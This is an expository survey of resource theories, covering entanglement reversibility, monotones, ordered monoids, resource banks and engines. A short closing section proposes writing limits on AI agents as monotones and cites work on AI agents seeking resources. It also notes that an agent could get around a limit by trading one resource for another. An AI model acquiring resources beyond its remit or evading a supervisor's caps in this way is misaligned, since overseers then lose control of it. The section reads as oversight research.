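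Researchers have also studied *completely PPT-preserving* operations, which turn PPT states into PPT states even when they act on only part of a larger system. Xin Wang and Runyao Duan had already found a gap between yield and cost for these operations, and *PPT Entanglement with Correlated Catalysis* (2026) proves that the theory remains irreversible even with catalysts that come back correlated with the system. According to *Reversibility of quantum resources through probabilistic protocols* (2023), reversibility is also impossible if free operations must meet the non-entangling condition for measurements as well as states, even if they may create a little entanglement in the way Brandão and Plenio allow.

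| Free operations | Is all entanglement reversible? |
|---|---|
| LOCC | No, only that of pure states |
| Completely PPT-preserving, with or without correlated catalysts | No |
| Non-entangling | No |
| Creating a total that tends to zero in generalized robustness | Yes |
| The same, with the dual condition added | No |
| Creating a total that grows more slowly than exponentially in negativity or standard robustness | No |

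All these answers assume an error that tends to zero. Kondra and colleagues show that allowing more error doesn't make the non-entangling case reversible. For ω, the gap between 0.585 and 1 remains for any fixed error below 1, and any attempt to beat either number has an error that approaches 1 exponentially fast. By the bound above, trying to get 600 pairs from 1000 copies gives an overlap of less than 1 in 30,000 with the desired state. *Quantum information processing under maximal distance measures* (2026) finds that using a stricter measure of error than the trace distance makes even pure states irreversible under non-entangling operations.

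### Entanglement batteries

Ganardi and colleagues kept LOCC but let Alice and Bob use an extra entangled system, the *battery*, and return it in a different state, provided that its entanglement has not decreased according to some measure E. If E is additive and finite, they can turn ρ into σ if and only if E(ρ) ≥ E(σ). If E is also asymptotically continuous, the conversion rate is E(ρ)/E(σ), and the theory is reversible. *Squashed entanglement*, which is based on the correlation that remains between Alice and Bob after accounting for a third party's information, is one measure with all these properties. The result appeared in May 2024, before the generalized Stein's lemma was proven, and doesn't rely on it.

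The battery starts in the state σ. Alice and Bob take σ out and put ρ in, each moving only the systems in their own laboratory. The battery's value of E has not fallen, because E(ρ) ≥ E(σ).

So the battery works like a shop that accepts any item in exchange for another of equal or lower listed price. It is no surprise that the price list then determines every trade. A different E gives a different second law, and LOCC by itself doesn't single out one of them. The squashed entanglement is positive for every entangled state, which means that Alice and Bob can put in enough copies of a bound entangled state and take out a standard pair. The battery's balance has not fallen, but LOCC can't turn its new contents back into even one pair. (Batteries for several resources at once come up in a later section.)

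Ganardi and colleagues also show what goes wrong if E is additive but not asymptotically continuous. With the logarithm of N as the measure, the law holds for exact conversions. But if Alice and Bob are allowed an error that tends to zero, they can turn n copies of some entangled states into more than n copies of the same state, which Ganardi and colleagues call *self-dilution*.

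## The general theory: categories, ordered monoids and prices, 2013 to 2023

Heat, entanglement and coherence each have their own definitions and theorems, but many of the arguments take the same form. In the 2010s, mathematicians and physicists began to look for results that hold for any choice of free operations. Some of these results take only a few lines to prove. The deeper ones concern additive monotones, which work like price lists, and determine exactly which conversions these monotones can rule out.

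### Resource theories as categories

A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. Coecke and colleagues take the objects to be resource objects and each arrow f: x → y to be a particular way of turning x into y using only free operations. If f turns x into y and g turns y into z, then doing f and then g is an arrow from x to z. Every object also has an arrow to itself, which stands for leaving it unchanged.

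In a *monoidal* category, objects and arrows can also be put side by side. Any two objects x and y have a combination x + y (most authors write x ⊗ y), and there is an empty object 0. If f turns x into y and h turns w into z, then f + h turns x + w into y + z. Suppose one cook bakes a cake and then ices it, while another washes a lettuce and then chops it. We can group the four steps by cook or by time, and both groupings must give the same arrow. The category is *symmetric* if the order in which we list the parts of a combination doesn't matter.

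Coecke and colleagues define a resource theory as a symmetric monoidal category. The two terms differ only in how we interpret the objects and arrows.

The theory of randomness is a small example. An object is a finite set of outcomes with a probability for each. An arrow is a rule that assigns an outcome of the second object to each outcome of the first, so that the probability of each outcome in the second is the total probability of the outcomes assigned to it. The rules "heads if the number is even" and "heads if the number is at most three" are two different arrows from a fair die to a fair coin. There is no arrow from the coin to the die, because a rule can't turn two outcomes into six. No number of fair coins can become a fair choice among three outcomes, because n coins only give probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/2ⁿ.

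### Starting from the free processes

Physicists usually start with a list of processes rather than conversions. Coecke and colleagues therefore begin with a category whose objects are types of system and whose arrows are all processes. Preparing a state counts as a process that starts from nothing. Some of the processes are free, and these must form a symmetric monoidal category with the same objects. The resource theory has the states as its objects, and an arrow from s to t is a free process that turns s into t. For randomness, the category of processes contains every process, whether or not it involves chance, and the free ones are those that involve none.

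As with coherence, the free states don't determine the free processes. Gonda (2021), in *Resource Theories as Quantale Modules*, compares LOCC with a smaller set of operations that lets Alice and Bob share random numbers in advance but not communicate. Both sets have the separable states as their free states, but they rank entangled states differently. Gonda recommends LOCC for studying a quantum network, whose users also have the ordinary internet, and the smaller set for experiments that assume the parties do not communicate.

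A choice that looks reasonable can also make the theory worthless. *Additive monotones for resource theories of parallel-combinable processes with discarding*, by Fong and Nava-Kopp, describes noisy channels by listing which outputs are possible for each input. The free processes are functions that encode and decode messages. The theory also includes a channel whose input alphabet has no symbols. When this empty channel is used in parallel with any channel g, the pair can't carry a message, because a message would need an input symbol for each channel. Every channel can therefore be converted into the pair, because the pair has no inputs to reproduce. Discarding the empty channel then leaves g, so every channel converts into every other.

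The same construction works when the resources are devices instead of states. Coecke and colleagues show that any way of using one device with free processes can be put in a standard form, with one free process before the device, one after it, and possibly a memory that bypasses it. In this scheme, teleportation converts a state into a channel. With several devices, the theory must also specify how the holder can connect them. Two radio links that each reach 50 kilometres can reach 100 if one can feed the other, but still only 50 if they must run side by side. Coecke and colleagues define one theory for devices that work only in parallel and another for devices that the holder can connect in any way.

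### Forgetting how a conversion works

If we only want to know whether a conversion is possible, we can write x ≽ y when there is at least one arrow from x to y and ignore everything else about the arrows. The objects, with the convertibility order ≽, the combination + and the empty object 0, then form an *ordered commutative monoid*.

In an ordered commutative monoid, x ≽ y implies x + z ≽ y + z, which assumes that the holder can keep z from interfering when converting x into y. Fritz discusses a chemical example in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*. Hydrogen peroxide slowly breaks down into water and oxygen, and acetanilide slows this down further. In the ordered monoid, however, adding acetanilide can never prevent the reaction, because Fritz imagines every molecule in its own box, and the chemist can leave the acetanilide in its box.

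### A complete family always exists

Coecke and colleagues prove that every resource theory has a complete family of monotones, one that decides every conversion. For each object b, let

M_b(x) = 1 if x ≽ b, and M_b(x) = 0 otherwise.

Each M_b is a monotone, because if x ≽ y and y can become b, then x can become b. The family is complete because whenever x can't become b, M_b(x) = 0 while M_b(b) = 1, so M_b rules out the conversion.

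The proof has little practical use, since computing M_b(x) means deciding whether x can become b, which was the original question. The family also contains one monotone for each object. Coecke and colleagues conclude that the interesting question is whether a smaller complete family exists, such as Vidal's d − 1 numbers for pure entangled states.

Fong and Nava-Kopp find convenient families for coding schemes. A coding scheme assigns a symbol to each item on a list, and several items may share a symbol. Suppose scheme A has one symbol shared by three items, another shared by two and a third used for only one, while scheme B has two symbols, each shared by two items.

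| Free operations, besides discarding separate parts | Complete family | A | B | Can A become B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling items and symbols | Number of symbols with exactly i items, for each i except 1 | One with two items, one with three | Two with two items | No |
| Relabelling, leaving out items, adding unused symbols | Number of symbols with at least i items, for each i from 2 up | Two with at least two, one with at least three | Two with at least two | Yes |

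Under the longer list of operations, the holder can leave out one of the three items that share a symbol. This raises the number of symbols with exactly two items from one to two, so that number is no longer a monotone.

These monotones are additive, because putting two schemes side by side adds their counts. Fong and Nava-Kopp warn that complete families of additive monotones often don't exist or are hard to compute.

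### Food and proficiency

Two theories can have the same order but combine objects differently. Coecke and colleagues compare a theory of food with one of proficiency. In the proficiency theory, (a, b) means level a in arithmetic and level b in biology, and the only free operation is forgetting. In both theories, (a, b) ≽ (a′, b′) exactly when a ≥ a′ and b ≥ b′. Amounts of food add, so (2,3) + (3,2) = (5,5). But a group is as proficient in each subject as its best member, so the same sum for proficiency is (3,3).

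Proficiency is *quality-like*, which means that x + x = x for every object x, where "=" means that the two sides are interchangeable. Having two equally good arithmeticians is no better than having one. Food is *quantity-like*, which means that

if x₁ + x₂ = y₁ + y₂ and x₁ ≽ y₁, then y₂ ≽ x₂.

If two baskets are worth the same and part of the first is at least as good as part of the second, the rest of the first can't be better than the rest of the second.

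In a quantity-like theory, nobody can copy anything of value for free. More precisely, x ≽ x + x holds only if 0 ≽ x. To prove it, note that x + x = (x + x) + 0. If x ≽ x + x, the definition applies with x₁ = x₂ = x, y₁ = x + x and y₂ = 0, and gives 0 ≽ x. (Conversely, if x is free, anyone who has one x can make another.)

Copying also limits what additive monotones can measure. If x ≽ x + x, then M(x) ≥ 2M(x) for every additive monotone M, so M(x) can't be positive. For example, if paper and ink are free, a recipe can be copied without limit, so no additive monotone gives it a positive value, however useful it is. In a quality-like theory, every additive monotone is 0 everywhere. Coecke and colleagues suggest using *supremal* monotones there, for which M(x + y) is the larger of M(x) and M(y).

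Asymmetry, the resource that lets a gyroscope show someone a direction, is at neither of these extremes. Coecke and colleagues recall that one paper seemed to prove that the relative entropy per copy determines conversion rates in every quantum resource theory, but another found different rates for asymmetry. The first result holds only if the relative entropy grows in proportion to the number of copies, and for asymmetry it grows only like the logarithm of that number.

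Classical logic and *linear logic* also differ in whether they allow copying. Mathematical propositions can be the objects of a resource theory, with proofs as arrows and "and" as the combination. In classical logic, P implies "P and P", so any proposition can be copied. In linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the 1980s, a proof normally has to use each premise exactly once, so using a premise consumes it.

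### When no catalyst can help

A further condition makes catalysts useless. A theory is *non-interacting* if producing two things together is never more than producing them separately. That is, whenever x ≽ y₁ + y₂, the object x must be interchangeable with some x₁ + x₂ such that x₁ ≽ y₁ and x₂ ≽ y₂. Coecke and colleagues prove that a theory that is both quantity-like and non-interacting has no catalysts:

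1. Suppose that x + z ≽ y + z.
2. Because the theory is non-interacting, x + z = x₁ + x₂ for some x₁ ≽ y and x₂ ≽ z.
3. Because it is quantity-like and x₂ ≽ z, it follows that x ≽ x₁.
4. Since x ≽ x₁ and x₁ ≽ y, x can become y without z.

Food meets both conditions, and borrowing food doesn't help anyone who has to return it uneaten. Proficiency is not quantity-like, and someone who knows no arithmetic can learn it from a borrowed teacher and return the teacher as proficient as before.

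Entanglement doesn't meet the other condition. By Nielsen's theorem, a state whose list has five equal entries can be converted into two standard pairs, whose combined list has four. But five is prime, so the first state is not a combination of two entangled states and can't be split into one part for each pair. The theorem that requires this condition therefore doesn't rule out the catalysts that Jonathan and Plenio found.

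Coecke and colleagues also give an example from geometry. Nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge. But if the page already shows one circle and a square of equal area, it becomes possible for any other circle, by scaling the square by the ratio of the two circles' radii. The original figure is a catalyst because it makes the construction possible and remains on the page afterwards.

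### What price lists leave out

Fritz shows that x ≽ y can fail even when f(x) ≥ f(y) for every additive monotone f. In his example, timber and nails can't become a table by themselves, but timber, nails, a saw and a hammer can become a table, a saw and a hammer. The tools add the same value to both sides, so every additive monotone gives timber and nails at least as high a value as the table, even for someone who has no tools and can't make one.

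(Constructor theory, which Fritz considers closely related to his own, makes such tools its basic idea. Its founder, the physicist David Deutsch, expresses physical laws as statements about which transformations are possible. A *constructor* is anything that brings about a transformation and can then do so again.)

Fritz therefore relaxes the order in three steps until additive monotones determine it. He first lets the holder borrow any catalyst. This allows him to introduce debts, where −x means owing x to a bank. A holder with a credit of x and a debt of y can reach a credit of x′ and a debt of y′ if x + y′ ≽ x′ + y. This step makes some theories trivial. In the theory of proficiency, anyone can borrow an expert in everything, so all objects become interchangeable.

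Next, he counts x as convertible into y if some number of copies of x can become the same number of copies of y. His example, from Claude Shannon's work on communication without errors, is a channel with five symbols arranged in a ring and numbered from 0 to 4. The receiver gets either the symbol that was sent or the next one around the ring, so they can confuse neighbouring symbols.

One use of this channel can safely distinguish only two messages, such as 0 and 2. Two uses can distinguish five, such as the pairs 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43, which is more than 2² = 4. Fritz finds by computer that three uses can distinguish at most ten, so they can't replace a perfect channel with eleven symbols. But six uses form three pairs and can distinguish at least 5³ = 125 messages, enough to replace two of these perfect channels, which need 11² = 121. If x is three uses of the ring channel and y is the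 eleven-symbol perfect channel, then x can't become y, but 2x ≽ 2y.

The numbers of copies of x that can be converted into equally many copies of y can form an irregular pattern. If three copies of x can become three of y, and five can become five, then the same is true for six, eight and every larger number, but the conversion may still be impossible for one, two, four and seven copies.

In some theories, converting in bulk gives no more than catalysts already do. Let "x or y" be an object that its holder can use either as x or as y, and suppose that + distributes over "or", as multiplication does over addition. If 2x ≽ 2y, then z = (x or y) is a catalyst, because

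x + z = (2x or x + y) ≽ (2y or x + y) = y + z.

Fritz takes this argument from work on entanglement. For the ring channel, z is a channel that lets the sender choose between three uses of the ring and one use of the perfect eleven-symbol channel. Anyone who borrows z can turn three uses of the ring into the eleven-symbol channel and return z.

Fritz lets the holder use up a *seed*, an extra resource that can be arbitrarily small compared with the amount converted. Under Lieb and Yngvason's stability axiom, such small additions make no difference.

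Fritz proves that, when catalysts, bulk conversion and seeds are all allowed, x can become y exactly when f(x) ≥ f(y) for every additive monotone f. The theorem requires a *generating pair*, two objects that in sufficient numbers can produce or absorb anything else. If disposal is free, one object is enough, provided that enough copies of it can become anything. For food, an apple and a banana together form such an object.

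So if one additive monotone rules out a conversion, it remains impossible no matter what the holder borrows and returns exactly, or how much they convert at once. If none rules it out, the conversion is possible with enough help, but that help may not be available. The ring channel shows that a conversion can be impossible without help even when an additive monotone doesn't rule it out. The mathematician László Lovász found a number that never rises when one such channel is converted into another and that multiplies when channels are combined, so its logarithm is an additive monotone. The number is √5 for the ring and 11 for the perfect channel with eleven messages. Three uses of the ring have the value 5√5 ≈ 11.18, which doesn't rule out eleven messages, but they can distinguish only ten.

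### Rates and a single scale of value

Additive monotones also limit conversion rates. If n copies of x can become m copies of y, then nM(x) ≥ mM(y), so when M(y) is positive the rate m/n is at most M(x)/M(y). Coecke and colleagues interpret this in terms of a market, where nobody can get more copies of y for an x than the price of x would buy. Fritz proves that the lowest of these limits is the actual rate:

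R(x → y) = inf f(x)/f(y),

where the infimum is over all additive monotones with f(y) ≠ 0. The formula applies to a *regularized* rate, which is defined slightly more generously than the plain one. It requires a generating pair, and both x and y must be freely disposable. It also concerns exact conversions, while the rates for entanglement allow an error that tends to zero.

The fruit baskets (2,3) and (3,2), for example, are incomparable. If an apple costs p and a banana q, the ratio of the first basket's price to the second's is (2p + 3q)/(3p + 2q). The ratio is lowest when bananas cost nothing, so (2,3) converts to (3,2) at a rate of 2/3. Three copies of (2,3) contain six apples and nine bananas, enough for two copies of (3,2). The reverse rate is also 2/3, so a round trip leaves 4/9 of the original number of baskets.

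In general, the fraction that survives a round trip from x to y and back is the lowest value of f(x)/f(y) divided by the highest, taken over all additive monotones f. Nothing is lost only if every f gives the same ratio. With the neighbour who swaps apples for bananas, both fruits must have the same price, and baskets can be exchanged in both directions at a rate of 1. Without the neighbour, converting in bulk doesn't help, because an apple still can't become a banana. By contrast, many copies of pure entangled states can be measured on a single scale, the entropy of entanglement.

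Fritz also gives conditions under which one additive monotone determines which conversions are possible, even for single objects. This result is closely related to the entropy and utility theorems. He calls the requirement extremely strong, but it is much weaker if the monotone only has to determine which conversions are possible with catalysts, many copies and seeds. Fritz also characterizes when one monotone is enough for this.

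The rate formula is often hard to use, because it requires knowing every additive monotone, or at least the one with the lowest ratio. For the ring channel, Lovász's number limits the rate to log₂ √5 ≈ 1.16 perfect bits per use, and sending one of the five messages in every two uses reaches that limit. For channels of this kind in general, the rate is the *Shannon capacity* of a graph, which Fritz describes as notoriously hard to compute.

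### Monotones from yield and cost

Gonda and Spekkens, in *Monotones in General Resource Theories*, criticize earlier researchers for seeking the one correct measure of a resource. They regard the convertibility order as fundamental and any single measure as an incomplete description of it. But monotones remain useful even to someone with an algorithm that can decide whether any particular conversion is possible. A few well-chosen monotones sometimes show, for example, how many objects can be mutually incomparable, which such an algorithm doesn't show directly.

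Their recipe can turn any numerical function W into a monotone, even if free operations can raise W itself. The *yield* of x is the highest value of W among the objects that x can become. If x ≽ y, x can become everything y can, so the yield of x is at least that of y. The *cost* of x is the lowest value of W among the objects that can become x. If x ≽ y, everything that can become x can also become y, so the cost of y is at most that of x.

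In the example of the neighbour who swaps fruit, let W be the total price of a basket when an apple costs 2 and a banana costs 1. A swap can raise W. The holder of (2,3) can swap all three bananas for apples, so the yield of (2,3) is 10. The cheapest basket that can become (2,3) is five bananas, so the cost of (2,3) is 5. Each piece of fruit, apple or banana, adds 2 to the yield and 1 to the cost, so no swap can raise either.

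The same construction appears in many of the earlier theories. If W is 1 for a single object b and 0 for all others, its yield is the monotone M_b from the existence proof. Lieb and Yngvason's two entropies for non-equilibrium states are also a cost and a yield, apart from a minus sign, with W defined only for equilibrium states. Gonda notes that the construction is a general way to extend a measure from some objects to others, for example from quantum states to channels.

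If W is defined only for standard objects, yield and cost also bound other measures. Suppose the standard objects are perfect channels and W is their number of symbols. One use of the ring channel can be converted into a perfect channel with at most two symbols, and producing the ring channel requires a perfect channel with at least three, so its yield is 2 and its cost is 3. Any monotone whose values multiply when channels are combined, and which equals 2 for a perfect two-symbol channel, must assign the ring channel a value between 2 and 3, as Lovász's √5 ≈ 2.24 does.

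Gonda and Spekkens also describe a more general method, which uses an order-preserving map from the objects to another ordered set whose monotones are already known. Nielsen's theorem provides such a map for entanglement. The map assigns a list of numbers to each pure state, so every known measure of a list's evenness becomes a measure of entanglement.

### Monotones that nobody can compute

A complete family of monotones can exist even when no program can compute it. Fritz's example is the set of *Turing machines*, the standard mathematical model of computer programs, with T ≽ S when T can simulate S. He points out that a program that computed a complete family could be used to solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

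Let U be a universal machine, which can simulate every other machine. For any program p, let T be a machine that runs p and then, if p finishes, behaves like U. If p never finishes, T never produces any output. So T ≽ U exactly when p finishes.

Suppose we had a complete family of monotones and a program to compute them. We could run p and meanwhile check the monotones one by one for one that is lower for T than for U. If p finishes, we see it finish. If it doesn't, then T can't simulate U, and because the family is complete we eventually find such a monotone. Either way we would learn whether p finishes, but Turing proved that no program can do this for every p. The family M_b still exists for Turing machines, but there is no general method for finding its values.

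## Exchange between several resources, 2018 to 2026

Each theory described so far has one restriction and therefore one list of free operations, but many tasks have several restrictions at once. In thermodynamics, for example, changing the state of a system can require both energy and information, and a suitable machine can trade one for the other. *The first law of general quantum resource theories* (Sparaciari, del Rio and colleagues, 2020; preprint 2018) gives general rules for such trades.

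### Several restrictions at once

The combined theory is built from a separate resource theory for each restriction, each with its own free operations and free states. An operation is free in the combined theory only if it is free in all the separate ones. This can only shorten the list of free operations, so every monotone of a separate theory is also a monotone of the combined theory, as is any weighted sum of these monotones with positive weights.

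Free states don't carry over as easily. For example, suppose a two-level system has an upper level ΔE above the lower one. If operations can't raise the average energy, the free state is the lower level, or *ground state*. If operations can't lower the entropy, the free state is the random state, in which both levels are equally likely. Measuring information as one bit minus the entropy, the ground state has no energy but one bit of information, while the random state has no information but an energy of ΔE/2. Each is a resource under the other restriction, so the combined theory has no free states. In the theory of food, by contrast, the basket (0,0) contains neither fruit. Other pairs of restrictions also share free states, which remain free in the combined theory.

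### Batteries and reversibility

Conversion rates are hard to define without free states. To turn 100 copies of one state into 120 of another, the agent has to add 20 systems in a free state, which may not exist. Sparaciari and colleagues therefore keep the number of systems fixed and give the agent one *battery* for each resource. Changing a battery's state changes only the amount of that battery's resource.

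Let M₁ and M₂ measure the two resources per copy. The theory has the property of *asymptotic equivalence* if the agent can turn many copies of ρ into equally many copies of σ, and back, exactly when M₁(ρ) = M₁(σ) and M₂(ρ) = M₂(σ). The error must tend to zero, and the agent may use an extra system whose size is negligible next to the number of copies. When ρ and σ differ in M₁ or M₂, the batteries make up the difference. Per copy, battery i gains

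ΔW_i = M_i(ρ) − M_i(σ).

The reverse conversion changes each battery by the same amount with the opposite sign, so a round trip leaves every battery unchanged and the theory is reversible. For instance, turning the ground state of the two-level system into the random state takes ΔE/2 from the energy battery and adds one bit to the information battery.

Under some further conditions, each measure is unique apart from its unit. The measure for energy is the average energy above the ground state, and the measure for most other resources is the relative entropy distance from the free states. Thermodynamics satisfies asymptotic equivalence, but Sparaciari and colleagues leave open which other combinations do.

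### The bank

Trading one resource for another requires an additional system called the *bank*. Sparaciari and colleagues compare it to a bank that changes pounds into euros without charging fees. Customers must hand over pounds to get euros, at an exchange rate that an ordinary customer's transaction doesn't change.

A state can serve as a bank if every state with less of one resource has more of the other, so that nobody can withdraw both at once. A heat bath qualifies because it has the lowest energy possible for its entropy. If we plot M₁ against M₂ for all states, the bank states form a curve along the lower left edge. The slope of the curve at a bank state is the exchange rate for that state, and we write the tangent there as αM₁ + βM₂ = constant.

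Suppose that the bank consists of n copies and that a trade moves each of them a small distance s along the curve. The curve departs from its tangent only by an amount proportional to s². To supply a fixed total W, s has to be about W/n, so the departures add up to roughly n(W/n)² = W²/n, which vanishes as the bank grows. In that limit, the batteries obey the *interconversion relation*

αΔW₁ = −βΔW₂.

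The bank is a catalyst that comes back slightly changed. In embezzlement, such a change made every conversion possible because the limit was only on how similar the returned state was to the original. Here the limit is on the change in αM₁ + βM₂, so the holder can't take one resource from the bank without supplying some of the other in return.

A bank must contain some of both resources to trade in both directions. If some state is free under both restrictions, the only states that qualify as banks contain neither resource, so they cannot be used for trade.

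For a heat bath at temperature T, the rate is kT ln 2 of energy per bit, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. Landauer's principle gives this as the least energy needed to erase one bit. Conversely, someone who knows which half of a box a gas particle is in can turn that bit into the same amount of work.

### A first law for resources

With a bank, the agent can pay more of one resource to save on the other, so turning ρ into σ no longer requires a fixed amount of each. Only one condition remains:

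αΔW₁ + βΔW₂ = D(ρ) − D(σ),

where D is the relative entropy distance from the bank state, and α and β are scaled to match. Sparaciari and colleagues call this the first law of multi-resource theories.

The ordinary first law follows when the bank is a heat bath at temperature T. The energy battery gains the energy that the system loses, −ΔU, and the information battery gains information equal to the system's increase in entropy, ΔS. D is proportional to the free energy, and the drop in free energy is the work W extracted from the system. In units of energy, the condition becomes −ΔU + TΔS = W. Since TΔS is the heat Q that the system absorbs, ΔU = Q − W. The same construction works for three or more resources, such as energy, angular momentum and information, with one weighted sum for all of them.

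### Trading energy for entanglement

In another example, Alice and Bob share pairs of qubits. The ground state of a pair is the *singlet*, (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2, which is as entangled as a standard pair. Three other states, the *triplets*, have energies higher by ΔE. The free operations cannot raise the average energy or the entanglement.

The bank is a large number of pairs, each a singlet with probability p₀ > 1/2 and a triplet otherwise. Each pair has energy (1 − p₀)ΔE above the ground state. Its entanglement is 1 − h(p₀), where h(p₀) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p₀.

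When Alice and Bob withdraw entanglement, p₀ falls, so more of the bank's pairs are triplets. The bank's energy therefore rises, and the energy battery has to supply the difference. The exchange rate is

ΔW_energy = −(ΔE / log₂(p₀/(1 − p₀))) · ΔW_entanglement.

For p₀ = 0.8 the logarithm is log₂ 4 = 2, so withdrawing one singlet takes energy ΔE/2. Withdrawing one from a bank of 1000 pairs lowers p₀ to about 0.7995, which raises the expected number of triplets from 200 to 200.5. At p₀ = 8/9 a singlet takes only ΔE/3. As p₀ approaches 1/2, the energy required grows without limit because the bank has almost no entanglement left.

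Sparaciari and colleagues keep this example simple by considering only mixtures that are at least half singlet, and by requiring free operations to preserve only the separable states among these. One of the operations they use could create entanglement from other separable states. They have not shown that the full theory of energy and entanglement is reversible, and all their results on exchange are for many copies.

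### What a bank does to limits

Suppose Alice and Bob's batteries contain 10 units of energy, each of size ΔE, and 3 singlets. Without a bank, free operations acting on the batteries alone can't raise either number, so Alice and Bob can't exceed a limit of 5 singlets. With a bank at p₀ = 0.8, each unit of energy can be exchanged for 2 singlets, and vice versa. They can then have as many as 23 singlets and no energy, or 11.5 units of energy and no singlets. Only the weighted sum, 2 × energy + singlets, still can't rise above its initial value of 23.

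Sparaciari and colleagues prove the general version of this. If the agent can add bank states freely, M₁ and M₂ are no longer monotones, and the only remaining measure is αM₁ + βM₂, up to the choice of unit and zero point. The neighbour who swaps apples for bananas had the same effect on price lists for fruit.

The weights depend on the bank, so a second bank with a different rate removes even this limit. At p₀ = 8/9 one unit of energy buys 3 singlets, and the bank at p₀ = 0.8 pays 1.5 units of energy for them. Alice and Bob can repeat this for as long as the two rates stay apart. (Each trade brings the rates of finite banks a little closer together.)

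### Engines that alternate between two restrictions

In thermodynamics, two banks with different rates correspond to two heat baths at different temperatures, and a heat engine trades between them. In *Resource engines*, Wojewódka-Ściążko, Puchała and Korzekwa (2023) note that two infinite baths supply unlimited work, which makes every conversion possible, at least between states without superpositions of different energies. They instead study what the baths can do to a system of fixed size, with no battery to collect the work.

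In a *resource engine*, Alice and Bob take turns operating on the same system, each with a different list of free operations. For a two-level system, let g be the probability of the ground state in equilibrium with a given bath. Contact with this bath can move the system's ground-state probability from p no further than 1 − p(1 − g)/g, so it changes nothing if p = g. Suppose Alice's cold bath has g = 0.9, Bob's hot bath has g = 0.6, and the system starts in equilibrium with the cold bath.

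| Step | Ground-state probability |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 |
| Hot bath | 0.400 |
| Cold bath | 0.956 |
| Hot bath | 0.363 |
| Cold bath | 0.960 |

The values approach 0.36 and 0.96, and the system can reach any value between them. It can therefore become colder than the cold bath and hotter than the hot one, but no number of steps takes it outside this range. The engine's limit is looser than the limit under either bath alone, but only an infinitely hot bath would make every probability reachable.

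*A Study in Thermal* (Czartowski and Bistroń, 2025) turns this into a general theory. An engine's free operations are all sequences of operations from either list, and its free states are all states these sequences can make from the free states of the two theories. Sparaciari and colleagues require every operation to obey all the restrictions, which preserves each theory's monotones, but each step of an engine has to obey only one restriction, so a monotone of one theory can rise during a step that belongs to the other.

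Czartowski and Bistroń define the *free advantage* of a state for a monotone M of one of the theories. It compares the highest value of M that the engine can reach from that state with the highest value of M among the other theory's free states. Like Gonda and Spekkens's yield, it can't increase under the engine's operations.

An engine can also produce a different kind of resource, entanglement. If two qubits, each in equilibrium with one of the baths above, are brought into contact with a common bath, the formula that Czartowski and Bistroń use gives a negativity of at most about 0.0015, compared with 0.5 for a standard pair. If the engine first drives one qubit to 0.96 and the other to 0.36, the same step gives about 0.154. With a single bath, free operations never entangle two qubits that start in equilibrium.

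### A budget as part of the object

Another way to limit conversions is to deduct them from a budget. *Temporal-Access Resource Theory for Continuous Process Tensors* (Wang 2026), a preprint from October, makes the agent's budget part of the resource object. A *process tensor* describes how a quantum device's output depends on its input and how the device responds to interventions along the way. Each of Wang's objects is a triple of a process, a description of when and how the agent can intervene, and a budget B. A conversion that uses c of the budget leaves B − c. Wang still calls such a conversion free if it meets certain structural conditions, so "free" here doesn't mean that it uses no budget.

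Doing nothing uses none of the budget, and two conversions in a row use at most the sum of what each uses alone. If the agent chooses at random between several procedures, the largest amount any of them uses is what counts against the budget, so the budget holds in every run and not just on average.

One example shows why the object must include the budget. A qubit interacts with its environment in two equal stages, and between them the agent can apply a pulse that makes the second stage undo the first. Perfect cancellation requires a total control action (pulse strength multiplied by time) of π, so the same process is less useful to an agent with a smaller budget. If the whole interaction instead takes place before the pulse, its overall effect on the qubit is the same when nobody intervenes, but the allowed pulses can't undo the damage.

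Let E_B(Λ) be the lowest error in a fixed task that the agent can reach with the process Λ and controls that cost at most B. Wang proves that if a conversion S costs c, then

E_{B−c}(SΛ) ≥ E_B(Λ).

In other words, a conversion can't improve performance if it draws on the agent's budget. After S uses c of the budget B, any control P still available to the agent uses at most B − c. S followed by P therefore uses at most B, so the agent could have applied this combination to Λ from the start. The best error available then was no higher than the error P achieves now. The argument fails if someone restores the budget to B after the conversion, because S and P together may then use more than B.

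A measure that is zero for worthless objects is often convenient. Wang therefore takes the lowest error achievable with a process that erases its input, called the baseline, and subtracts the error E_B(Λ) from it, counting negative results as zero. This difference is a monotone if the baseline stays the same, but Wang warns that this is not guaranteed if the baseline changes. For example, if a conversion raises the error from 0.40 to 0.45 and the baseline from 0.50 to 0.70, the difference rises from 0.10 to 0.25 even though performance has become worse.

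Wang proves that, for transmitting an unknown d-level state, the baseline is 1 − 1/d² (3/4 for a qubit) regardless of the remaining budget, so the difference is a monotone. For any other task, the same conclusion first requires a proof that the baseline doesn't depend on the remaining budget.

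## Writing a cap on an AI agent as a monotone

When Alice and Bob could trade energy for entanglement at a bank, a limit on either resource alone stopped working, but a limit on the right weighted sum of the two still held. An AI agent that can buy or sell computing time is in a similar position. A supervisor who wants a limit the agent can't get around by trading could therefore look for a monotone and limit that.

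### Who has suggested it

In a comment on *Compounding Resource X*, a LessWrong forum post by Raemon dated 11 January 2023, a reader suggested something similar. The commenter asked whether people working on AI alignment could borrow resource theories from quantum thermodynamics to reason more precisely about the constraints they want. The commenter described this very tentative suggestion as "babbling" based on a similarity of words between the two fields, and wondered what would happen if one replaced entanglement and purity with corrigibility (not resisting correction) and interpretability (being understandable to people). Someone replied that this was an interesting metaphor but warned against applying it too literally. Neither of them defined free operations for an AI agent. Corrigibility and interpretability are also properties of a system rather than things it can hold and use up,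 so money and computing time are easier places to start.

A more formal model of agents and resources already existed in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a 2016 workshop paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. It put into mathematics Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources. The agent in the model acts in several regions of a world, and its actions use up resources and produce others that it can use later. An agent that cares about only some of the regions will usually still take resources from the rest if they help it in the regions it cares about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the subject as strategies that tend to be useful for most possible ends.

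People disagree about how much the model tells us about real systems. *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, a forum post about the paper, describes it as a reasonable toy model but leaves open how relevant it is to reality. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* critically examines it along with other theorems. Either way, the model is about why an agent would gather resources, and a supervisor still has to work out which limits would hold.

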